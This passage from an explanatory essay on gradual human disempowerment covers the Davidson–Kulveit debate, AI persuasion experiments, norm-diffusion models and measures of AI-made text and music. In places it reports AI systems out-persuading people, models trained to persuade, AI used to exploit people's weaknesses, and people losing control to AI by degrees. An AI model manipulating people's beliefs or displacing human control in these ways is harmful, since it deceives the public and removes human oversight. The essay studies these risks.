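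Kulveit seems right to reply that having money does not determine what people want. But some wants are easier to change than others, and Davidson's argument relies on one of the strongest, the wish to stay alive. To defeat the argument, Kulveit has to show that culture can overcome that wish or get round it.

The Xhosa case shows how an idea can bypass the survival instinct. The believers wanted to live. They expected to be richer and better fed than ever, and they dug new corn pits and built cattle folds in preparation. People died because the prophecy misled them about what would happen next, and having money to back their survival instinct would not have protected them from that.

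The same events count against Davidson's other safeguard, that people will copy those who visibly flourish. The minority who refused to kill their cattle still had them while the believers went hungry. According to Peires, Nongqawuse and her uncle blamed these unbelievers for each failed date. The pressure on them grew after every failure, until believers were trying to kill the unbelievers' herds and destroy their gardens. Chief Feni opposed the killing through the great disappointment of February 1857. He began to slaughter in April, after the prophecy had plainly failed, because lungsickness had reached his own cattle.

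The Xhosa were desperate and the movement lasted only thirteen months, so people in calmer conditions may learn from their neighbours more readily. But copying successful neighbours works only if people agree on why those neighbours succeeded. A believer who thinks the dead have not risen because his neighbour kept his cattle will blame the neighbour rather than copy him.

### Who would own the wealth

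Davidson's argument also requires people to keep most of the money, even though he accepts that they would no longer earn wages. People own the shares, land and machines, so the profits would go to them, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages too, competition among them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He also sketches a scheme in which the state gives everyone some capital, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the returns.

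Kulveit answers that people would then rely far more on the state, which would have to enforce their property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asks why this would be riskier than relying on the state today. One participant answers that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. The participant also points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so the biggest gains might go to a few insiders.

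Kulveit also doubts that people who hold money in name necessarily decide how it is spent. The British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king, who centuries ago had a large say in taxes and could spend the proceeds, now has hardly any such power. Another reader objects that kings did not lose this power peacefully, since Charles I was executed in the process, and that a similar loss to AI systems would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual change. This objection weakens the example but doesn't settle whether owners who delegate every decision still control their money.

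These arguments concern an economy that does not exist yet, and neither Davidson nor Kulveit offers figures that could settle them. But Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital, so their preferences would weigh heavily in human demand. In a town of 1,000 people where ten residents own half the wealth, those ten would have as much say over which films and schools get funding as the other 990 combined. Someone who wanted to redirect the town's spending could start by persuading those ten, so the town's safety would depend heavily on how easily they change their minds.

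### Truthful advice

If false beliefs can lead people to act against their wish to live, people need some way to find out the truth. Some of the Xhosa did find out, including Mjuza, the son of a war-doctor. Peires writes that Mjuza was ready to believe the prophecies until he visited Nongqawuse and concluded that she was a fake. Most people never made the journey and relied on rumour.

Davidson thinks AI systems could give people much better information than rumour does. If developers solve alignment, leaders and owners will be able to ask a truthful and extremely capable assistant where their decisions are heading, and he expects them to want to. A participant in the discussion asks why, in that case, political leaders so often appoint and listen to bad advisers when they could have good ones. Davidson partly concedes the point. He thinks AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future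 much worse than it could have been, but finds it less plausible that they would fail to warn people of a threat to everyone's lives.

That concession matters for culture, where the loss would usually be of the milder kind. An adviser can say that a plan will leave a city without food, but would find it much harder to say whether the engineer's grandchildren or his companion should have the £2 million. An honest adviser might decline to answer.

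### How persuasive AI systems are

The dispute over persuasion has better evidence than those over capital and advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments conducted between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 paid online participants. In three of them, participants rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the statement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

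The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. They included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
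|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

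Much of the AI systems' lead comes from the quantity of text they produce, which suggests that they persuade more through a large supply of arguments than through eloquence. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of factual claims in a conversation was also a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims.

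The study also gives reason to doubt that people will favour truthful advisers. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants could hardly tell the difference. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People who cannot tell an honest system from a dishonest one cannot reward the honest one by switching to it. However, someone taking advice about her life savings would have more reason to check than a survey participant, and might ask a second AI system to do it.

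In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. This is direct evidence that an AI system can influence what people do with their own money, though the sums were small.

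Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

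The setting also limits what can be concluded. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, unlike most people who see a political message. Their partners were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, which slowed them down. The conversations were also in writing. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, a smaller experiment from June 2026, AI systems were also more persuasive than neutral conversations when they spoke aloud, but only 24 people took part in that version, and they could read a transcript as they listened. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how AI speech compares with a person's.

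Kulveit's argument concerns years of exposure, which a single conversation cannot reproduce. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and these shifts added up, ten conversations would move someone by 19 points. They may not add up, since a second conversation might only restore what had faded after the first. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with 616 participants, notes that researchers also do not yet know how beliefs shift over the course of routine conversations, without overt persuasion. The engineer's evenings with his companion are of this kind. The policy experiments also measured views on UK policies, not commitments like the one he changed, which was whom he wants to provide for.

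People also chose what the AI systems argued for. Developers can go beyond instructing a model and train it to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues, and some of the models had received extra training for this purpose. Based on the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could flow to those who can afford the most capable systems, or to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. More hopefully, they also consider that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

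A concentration of influence would fit Davidson's expectations better than Kulveit's, because the owners of AI systems would stay in charge while other people's preferences shifted to suit the owners. Kulveit's stronger claim requires the owners' aims to change too, without anyone intending it. Researchers could begin to test this by randomly assigning people different AI assistants for a year, without instructing the assistants to persuade them, and then comparing what people buy, whom they support and what they write in their wills.

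## Calculating how fast a preference spreads and when it outlasts the pressure

An experiment like that would show how many people change their minds in a year. Even small yearly changes can add up over a generation, and some last after their cause has gone. A simple model shows when that happens. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for attitudes to AI.

### A norm with a steady advantage

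The mother in the invented school thinks that a child taught by a person is getting second best. Let p be the share of parents who agree with her. Suppose that each parent compares notes once a year with another parent, met at random. A parent who disagrees with her and meets one who agrees changes sides with probability s, and nobody changes in the other direction. Such meetings are most common when the two sides are equal in size, so the yearly change in p is

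dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

*Model 3*, part of an online tutorial on modelling cultural evolution, derives the same rule in yearly steps, where next year's share is p + s·p(1 − p). If s is 0.10 and 5 per cent of parents hold the view, next year's share is 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5.5 per cent. When half of parents hold it, the same s adds 2.5 percentage points that year. Yearly steps give slightly slower growth than the continuous equation, because they add each year's converts only at the end of the year.

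In practice some parents would change back, and s is then the difference between the two rates. If 15 per cent of such meetings convert a parent to the view and 5 per cent convert a parent away from it, s is still 0.10. Growth incentives enter the model through s, which would rise if AI tutors became cheaper, schools advertised them, or AI systems themselves kept recommending the view.

The odds that a parent holds the view, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor every year. They are 1 to 19 when 5 per cent of parents hold it and 1 to 1 when half do, so they have to grow 19-fold, which takes ln(19)/s, or about 2.94/s, years. That is about 147 years if s is 0.02, 29 years if s is 0.10, and 6 years if s is 0.50. Anyone who expects most parents to hold the view within thirty years is assuming an s of at least about 0.10.

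Over time, p follows an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, argues that this shape is evidence of copying. If people tested each new practice for themselves and ignored their neighbours, adoption would be fastest at the start, but most of the curves in the research he reviews are S-shaped. *Model 3* warns that many other processes also produce S-curves, so the shape of a graph of AI use would not be enough to tell why people were using it.

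### Conformity and the tipping point

People also adopt a view because it is common. *Model 5*, from the same tutorial, represents conformity by having each person look at three others. If two of the three hold the view, someone without any bias adopts it two times in three, and a conformist adopts it a little more often. Let c be the strength of conformity. A value of 0.10 is mild, since it raises the conformist's chance from 67 to 70 per cent when two of the three hold the view and lowers it from 33 to 30 per cent when only one does. With this pull towards the majority, the equation becomes

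dp/dt = p(1 − p)[s + c(2p − 1)]

The term 2p − 1 is negative while fewer than half of parents hold the view and positive once more than half do. Conformity therefore holds back a rare norm and helps a common one. The two forces balance where s + c(2p − 1) equals zero, which gives a tipping point of

p* = 1/2 − s/(2c)

The norm spreads above the tipping point, p*, and recedes below it. With c at 0.10 and s at 0.04, p* is 30 per cent. A tipping point exists only if s lies between −c and c. If s is larger than c, the norm spreads however few people start with it, and if s is below −c, it recedes however many people hold it. Henrich derives a formula of the same form for the point at which an innovation "takes off".

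Henrich's best-known example is hybrid corn in two farming communities in Iowa. The seed took nine years to reach 20 per cent of farmers and only six more to reach 99 per cent. A constant s of about 1.0 would fit those last six years. But tracing the same s back over the first nine years implies a starting share of about one farmer in 30,000, and the two communities had far fewer farmers than that, so something must have slowed adoption at first. Henrich thinks it was conformity, but seed that improved from year to year would also have spread slowly at first, and AI tutors might do the same.

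In *Understanding Norm Change* (2017), people conform because they need to coordinate with one another, whether or not they enjoy fitting in. When that need is strong, either of two norms can be stable, and a society takes longer to leave the old one even if the new one is far more beneficial. The pressure to conform also varies between countries. *Tipping Points for Norm Change in Human Cultures* (2018) cites research that finds stricter norms in populations that have faced greater threats, so a preference for AI tutors might spread in one country and stall in another where the tutors are just as good.

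The tipping point is a problem for the argument about growth incentives, because a rare norm with a modest advantage dies out. If 5 per cent of parents hold the view and c is 0.10, the view spreads only if s is above 0.09. A moderate incentive may achieve nothing even if it lasts for decades, whereas a strong one might need to last only until the norm passes its tipping point.

### When the norm outlasts the incentive

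If AI tutors lose their price advantage and s falls from 0.04 to zero, the tipping point moves from 30 to 50 per cent. If 45 per cent of parents hold the view by then, it recedes, but if 60 per cent do, it keeps spreading until nearly everyone holds it, even though the incentive is gone. The share of parents who hold the view would take about 52 years to fall from 45 to 10 per cent, or about 38 years to rise from 60 to 90 per cent.

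This is hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause has gone and undoing it takes an opposite push. With c at 0.10, the same incentive has different effects on a rare norm and a common one:

| Yearly advantage (s) | Norm that 10% hold | Norm that 90% hold |
|---|---|---|
| +0.09 | Spreads | Spreads |
| +0.04 | Recedes | Spreads |
| 0 | Recedes | Spreads |
| −0.04 | Recedes | Spreads |
| −0.09 | Recedes | Recedes |

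To reverse a norm that 90 per cent hold, s has to fall below −0.08. Human tutors therefore have to be clearly better value than AI tutors; matching them on price or being slightly better value isn't enough. Without conformity, the norm would stay where it was when the incentive ended, and any advantage for human tutors, however small, would begin to undo it.

Keeping the incentive for a few more years can determine whether the norm survives. Suppose 5 per cent of parents hold the norm and a strong incentive raises s to 0.20. If the incentive lasts 20 years, the norm reaches about 44 per cent and then fades. If it lasts 25 years, the norm reaches about 70 per cent and keeps spreading after the incentive ends.

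Some governments and organisations use this effect on purpose. Henrich describes "pump-priming" payments, which reward people for adopting an innovation until it passes a critical share, often estimated at 20 to 30 per cent. He reports that these payments often work, but not always. In the model, a tipping point that low means that, after the payments stop, the innovation keeps an advantage of its own about half as strong as conformity. A norm with no remaining advantage would need a majority. A company that sold AI tutors below cost for some years might push parents past either tipping point without meaning to change what parents admire.

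By the same arithmetic, a push to reverse the norm can also be temporary. If s were −0.12, a norm that 90 per cent hold would fall to half in about 33 years. If s were −0.20, it would take about 15 years. Below half, conformity would work against the norm even if the push stopped.

AI systems could change c as well as s. Brinkmann and colleagues note that ranking algorithms typically put popular items first, and that Twitter's follow recommendations disproportionately benefited users who already had the most followers. If parents got their opinions from feeds ranked this way and c rose to 0.20, the tipping point with s at 0.04 would rise from 30 to 40 per cent, and reversing a norm that 90 per cent hold would require an s below −0.16. Popularity rankings would therefore make a preference for AI harder to establish and, once established, harder to reverse.

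### Share of output and share of people

The selection equation also describes how a fast-growing community gains a larger share of the economy without converting anyone, as in the earlier example of sceptics and enthusiasts. Suppose a community that relies heavily on AI makes up a tenth of a country's population and produces a tenth of its output. If the community's output grows 7 percentage points faster each year than everyone else's, it will produce half of the total after ln(9)/0.07 years, or about 31. A 7-point gap would be very large between countries, but not between young and old companies.

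The community's share of output would follow an S-curve, like a spreading norm. But if nobody joins the community and both groups have children at the same rate, the community still contains only a tenth of the people after 31 years, although each member by then produces nine times as much as each outsider.

The community's culture spreads only if outsiders imitate its members or depend on them. Imitation is plausible, since people often copy the successful. Henrich's example is that some Americans would shave their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan did, although his haircut had nothing to do with his success. *Model 4*, from the same tutorial, also notes that the traits people copy may or may not be the ones that made someone successful. After 31 years, half of outsiders' role models would come from the fast-growing community if outsiders chose them in proportion to income,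 compared with a tenth if they chose at random.

People could adopt the community's practices out of dependence rather than admiration, like the tenant who hated using an AI system to answer letting agents. Output figures can't show whether either process is happening.

### Whether AI speeds up cultural change

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make culture evolve much faster, because far more computing power would go into producing and testing cultural variants. They consider this dangerous even if people still select the variants. Practices that came to balance competing interests over centuries could disappear quickly, and people would have less time to learn to resist harmful ideas.

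If AI makes all copying three times as fast, the right-hand side of the equation triples. With s at 0.10 and no conformity, the norm goes from 5 per cent to 50 per cent in about 10 years instead of 29. With conformity and no incentive, a norm at 45 per cent shrinks to 10 per cent in about 17 years instead of 52. Faster copying shortens both the shift and the reversal but doesn't move the tipping point, so speed alone doesn't make a change permanent.

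The argument is stronger if views spread faster but people don't notice harm and act on it any sooner. Suppose the harm from AI tutoring becomes visible only after 20 years, when the first pupils have grown up, and the government then removes the incentive. In the earlier example, with s at 0.20 and c at 0.10, about 44 per cent of parents hold the view by that time, and it fades. If copying is twice as fast under the same incentive, about 99 per cent hold it, and it stays. AI could also help researchers detect the harm sooner. If they detected it after 10 years, then even with the faster copying, about 44 per cent of parents would hold the view when the incentive ended.

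Kulveit and colleagues list some dangers under speed that are actually changes in s, a norm's advantage. A company that uses AI to find out which messages exploit people's weaknesses increases the advantage of its preferred norm, and that does move the tipping point. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to produce more extreme ideologies, which would add new competitors rather than speed up the copying of existing ones.

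Copying may also speed up while invention slows down. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn a skill by imitating the best performer they can find. Some use no AI, some use it as a "complement" that gives suggestions while they do most of the work, and others use it as a "substitute" that does most of the work. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces mistakes in learning but also makes people's results more alike, and that both effects are stronger when AI is a substitute.

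In one comparison by Zhong and colleagues, complementary use cuts the learning error by 20 per cent and the spread of results by 5 per cent, while substitution halves both. Suppose that without AI a typical learner falls 2 points short of the best performer, and the spread is 1 point. In the bell-like curve they use, the average result is 0.577 times the spread above the typical result, and the best of 1,000 results is about 7.5 times the spread above the typical result.

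| AI use | Average learner, compared with the previous best | Best of 1,000 learners, compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.42 | +5.48 |
| Complement | −1.05 | +5.51 |
| Substitute | −0.71 | +2.74 |

The average learner does best by substitution, letting AI do most of the work. But the next generation learns from the best performer, and a group that relies on substitution advances about half as fast. In the simulations, substitution drove out the other two strategies when anyone could copy anyone else's use of AI. Complementary use could win when people copied mainly within their own group, because groups that used AI this way eventually pulled ahead and others imitated them. This happened in one run with 85 per cent of contacts inside the group, but repeated runs with other settings required more than about 90 per cent.

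This is the published model closest to the argument about growth incentives, since each person's gain leads to a collective loss, but it concerns skill and ways of working, not whether people admire AI. The success of substitution also depends on the assumption that AI improves the average result, yet AI tools slowed down experienced programmers in one trial that He and colleagues summarise. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong quantitative evidence, and that faster learning with AI might make up for the lost variety.

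### What the model leaves out

The equations treat every parent as equally likely to meet every other. In *Modelling cultural evolution*, a survey of the field, Jansson (2026) calls such models "mean-field" and distinguishes them from models of social networks. Networks matter because a norm that is rare in a country can be common in one town or profession. If 5 per cent of adults admire AI but 60 per cent of software developers do, conformity already favours the norm among developers.

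*Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) simulates such networks. A tightly connected tenth of the population starts with a new norm. At each turn, one person either copies a neighbour or compares how much each norm would benefit them, given what their neighbours do. In networks of close-knit neighbourhoods with a few long-distance ties, a clear boundary separated the conditions in which the new norm took over from those in which the old one survived. More conformist populations took longer to reach the critical share but then finished the change faster. Adding some long-distance ties sped up adoption, but when the new norm was only slightly better, adding too many slowed it down, because people no longer had several neighbours who had already switched.

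In networks where a few people have very many contacts, Lorenzetti and colleagues found no comparable boundary. The result depended heavily on whether one of those people was among the first adopters. If attitudes to AI spread through networks like this, a 30 per cent tipping point would mean little, because a few celebrities could matter more than the national share of adopters.

The model also leaves out generational change, since parents in it can change their minds at any age. Suppose that people keep for life the view they form when young, and that young adults replace 2 per cent of the adult population each year. Even if every newcomer held the norm, it would take about 32 years to go from 5 per cent to half. A reversal would face the same limit. *Model 6*, from the same tutorial, examines the related claim that culture changes faster than genes because people learn from their peers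 as well as their parents. If AI companions became an important influence on adults, views might change faster than generational replacement alone would allow.

The model also leaves out deliberate choice. A parliament can change s within a year through a tax, a subsidy or a ban. Parents who see the norm approaching a tipping point can organise to stop it getting there, and companies can organise to push it there.

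Finally, s may change as the norm spreads. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) simulates 1,000 people who either learn on their own or copy others. Copying is easier, but it works only if others are still learning on their own. Copying spreads until it loses its advantage, and the population ends up understanding the world no better than if everyone had learned alone. The result is the same when people can also learn from an AI system that learns from them. If relying on AI loses its advantage in this way, the norm could stop spreading partway. For example, if s starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.02 for every ten percentage points of adoption, it reaches zero when half of parents hold the view, and without conformity the norm settles there.

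New variants can also prevent a complete takeover. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who choose and instruct AI assistants by imitating users who get better results in games of cooperation. Because new strategies keep appearing, the population never settles on a single one, and its mix fluctuates around a stable pattern. The analysis describes where selection leads but doesn't estimate how long it takes. Dating any of these changes realistically would require measured values, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists calibrating such models with experiments and field data as future work.

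Researchers could start by separating s from c, using surveys of two towns where AI tutors cost the same and work equally well. In the first town, 20 per cent of parents might prefer AI tutors to human ones, and in the second, 60 per cent. If conformity is weak, the odds of a parent having this preference should grow at about the same rate in both towns. If s is 0.04 and c is 0.10, the preference would become less common in the first town and more common in the second. The towns would have to be alike in other ways, or researchers might mistake the effect of a difference in income or schooling for conformity.

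## Measuring changes in what people read, write and choose

Surveys of parents in two towns would measure a single preference. To tell whether a whole culture is moving towards AI, researchers also need to know who makes what people read and hear, who decides which of it gets seen, how varied it is, and what people choose with and without knowing the source. If AI-made songs become more common, AI may only have made songs cheaper to produce, which is a change in supply. If people play them more often, behaviour has changed. Preferences have changed only if people would now pick such songs over others that are just as easy to find. The argument about growth incentives is mainly about preferences, but most available figures measure supply.

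### Two proposed indices

Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1, where a higher score is meant to show more human influence.

- Production is 1 − Σ α·A, where A is AI's share of the time people spend on one kind of culture, such as music, and α is that kind's weight.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what to show people that a human being can overrule and sometimes does. Channels that reach more people count for more.
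- Participation is the share of social time that people spend with one another and not with AI systems.
- Diversity is the variety of AI output divided by the variety of the country's human output, up to a maximum of 1. Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is highest when output falls evenly into many categories.

Suppose human writers in an invented country use four languages equally, for an entropy of 2 bits. In the first year AI systems write equally in two of the languages (1 bit), and in the second year equally in three (about 1.58 bits), so diversity rises from 0.50 to 0.79. Between the two years, AI's share of reading time rises from 16 to 40 per cent, while its share of music stays at 4 per cent. If reading and music have equal weight, production falls from 0.90 to 0.78. People also spend a little more of their social time with AI systems.

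| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Selection | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Participation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Diversity | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Index with 40% each on production and participation, 10% each on the others | 0.83 | 0.79 |

When the four scores are weighted equally, human influence appears to have grown in a year when people read far more machine writing and talked more to machines. This happens because the diversity score rises when AI systems learn another language. Speakers of that language may welcome the change, but it is odd to count it as human influence. Publishing the four scores separately would avoid the problem.

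The weights inside the production score matter too. Sahoo wants a regulator to step in whenever any of the four scores falls by more than a set number of points within twelve months. If the limit is 5 points, the 12-point fall in production triggers a review. But if the country gives music nine tenths of the weight, production falls by only 2.4 points, from 0.948 to 0.924. Participation falls by exactly 5 points, which does not exceed the limit, so there is no review. Sahoo would let citizens' assemblies set the weights, which would make them more legitimate, but the choice of weights could still determine whether a review takes place.

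Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours about a different project, a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index that Jan Kulveit, Deger Turan and others were working on. It would consist of concrete questions about the future, so that experts and skilled forecasters who disagree with the argument could put probabilities on it without writing a paper of their own. Good questions are hard to find. Duvenaud had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, since a sharp fall might mean that people had become too isolated to meet, but it might also mean a medical breakthrough. The share of income going to humans seems a safer measure, but he expects people to fight over who counts as human once there are hybrids of humans and AI. He also thinks that people could be treated well until the day they lose control, like a turkey that the farmer feeds every morning. That worry resembles Sahoo's idea of a displacement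 nobody can recognise, although dated forecasts can at least be checked and found wrong.

### How much text AI writes

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of the public web, taken by the Common Crawl archive between January 2019 and August 2026. AI-detection software makes mistakes, such as flagging some pages from 2019, when hardly anyone could have used AI to write them. The researchers used these false alarms and test texts of known origin to correct their counts. They estimate that by August 2026 AI had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of pages long enough to judge. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

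| Pages | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Sites with the strongest links from other sites | 11.6% |
| Sites with the weakest links | 27.5% |

Most of the growth came from obscure sites. Those with the weakest links include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. AI text is rarest on the few hundred best-connected sites, where someone who followed links at random would spend about 30 per cent of their time. Such a reader would therefore see less AI writing than the figure of 24 per cent suggests, though real readers don't follow links at random.

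Counts of AI content on new pages vary widely. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of mostly machine-written websites, cites a 2025 count by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found some AI content on 74 per cent of new pages. Visokay and colleagues report that the firm Graphite found AI's share of new English-language articles roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI in about 9 per cent, mostly in small local papers. AI's share of all pages can keep rising after its share of new pages has levelled off, because new pages keep replacing or outnumbering old ones.

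These figures show a change in supply and in how people write. They don't measure whether readers like the result, and they include both pages written entirely by AI and pages where AI only corrected a person's grammar.

The argument about growth incentives would predict this gap between commercial and government pages. The gap shrinks from 23.6 to 18.9 points when Visokay and colleagues compare pages of similar length, language and prominence, but that comparison is uncertain because few government pages closely match the typical page. Governments may also have stricter rules about AI or leave old pages online for longer, and either could explain the gap instead. Stronger evidence would show that businesses that used AI for their writing grew faster than similar businesses that did not, and that their rivals then copied them.

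### Songs for an audience of bots

Money has a much clearer role in music. The French streaming service Deezer uses its own software to detect songs made entirely by AI. The Decoder's *The flood of AI music* reports that Deezer received about 10,000 such songs a day in early 2025 and nearly 75,000 a day by April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that the number had reached nearly 90,000 a day by June, and that on peak days these songs made up more than half of everything Deezer received.

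People rarely choose to play AI songs on Deezer. According to Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an announcement from Deezer, these songs account for between 1 and 3 per cent of all plays, and up to 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Streaming services divide royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs and have bots play them. A man in North Carolina pleaded guilty to collecting more than $8 million this way. If the 85 per cent figure is right, people choosing to hear AI songs account for between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of plays on Deezer.

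A growth incentive therefore transformed the supply of music without any change in taste, since the fraud works best if no one notices the songs. An index that counted uploads would show a radical change, which is a good reason to count people's attention instead, as Sahoo does.

Still, the low number of plays doesn't show that listeners would reject AI songs if they came across them. Deezer keeps the songs it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people rarely hear one without looking for it. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a reason to make the problem look large. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of some 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one AI song in their playlists. One song in a library of hundreds is weak evidence of a preference,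 but it shows that AI songs reach ordinary listeners on other services. A song made with the AI music generator Suno reportedly reached number one on the American iTunes chart, though Simpson points out in *Daily deliveries keep increasing* that so few people now buy music there that it is unclear how many sales this took.

### Choosing with and without a label

In a blind test, people judge a work without knowing who or what made it. The best-known example is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which Sahoo cites as a sign that AI can compete with people on quality. Non-expert readers saw poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT, and guessed the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. They also rated the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.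 Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence.

If so, the study doesn't show that AI changed anyone's preferences. People liked plain, regular verse long before ChatGPT, and AI now supplies more of it. The study also used an early model, so it provides little evidence of how current systems compare with good living poets.

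Porter and Machery found that readers rated a poem lower when told that AI had written it. People also rate other kinds of work lower when told that AI made them. In a blind test in Deezer's first survey, in November 2025, 97 per cent of participants failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. Only 3 per cent succeeded, although someone guessing at random about each song would get all three right one time in eight. The AI songs may have sounded more human than the human one, or the survey may have counted anyone who was unsure as having failed. Yet 45 per cent of streaming users in the same survey said they would like to filter out AI music.

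A year later the figure was 41 per cent. That is a slight move towards acceptance, but the share of people who said they would try a fully AI-made song out of curiosity fell from 66 to 61 per cent. Deezer has promised to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes AI songs from search results. The number of people who turn it on will be better evidence than either survey, because what people say about AI music may differ from what they do.

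The Decoder describes a *Rolling Stone* investigation which found that leading music producers and songwriters use AI generators but keep quiet about it for fear of a backlash. Their behaviour has changed, but the norm against using AI is still strong enough that they hide it. Something similar may have happened in literature. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because detection software had flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI, and the question remains unsettled. But the judges had already chosen the story as the best, and only its possible origin put the prize in doubt.

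Blind ratings therefore show how much people like the work itself, while the drop after labelling shows how much they care that a person made it. Competition to produce cheap, appealing work could raise blind ratings for years without affecting this penalty. If the penalty shrank when researchers repeated the same test with the same kinds of people over several years, that would be much better evidence of a changed norm than rising blind ratings. The penalty also protects human artists only where people learn whether a person or an AI made the work, so it could stay just as strong in surveys while having less and less effect on what people buy.

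### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, above all "delve", far more often than people do. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences and found that words typical of language models had become more common in both. However, some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write.

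Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and later extended their recordings to April 2026. They used software to pick out unscripted conversation, which left 824,634 episodes. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The combined use of these words had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers count any later gap between the two as ChatGPT's effect.

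| Podcasts | "Delve", 13–18 months after release | Last six months of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All subjects | +9% | −35% |

The increase was clearest in science and technology podcasts, where speakers had probably seen the most AI writing. Sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, although the change was clear for only 13 of them.

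Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, when newspapers and social media were discussing it as a sign of AI writing, and then fell below its level before the rise. OpenAI also changed its models so that they used the word less. The fall suggests that some people began to avoid the word, because merely hearing it less from ChatGPT should have returned their use to about the earlier level. However, the evidence for a drop below that level is strongest in the sample covering all subjects, where the earlier rise had been weak. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

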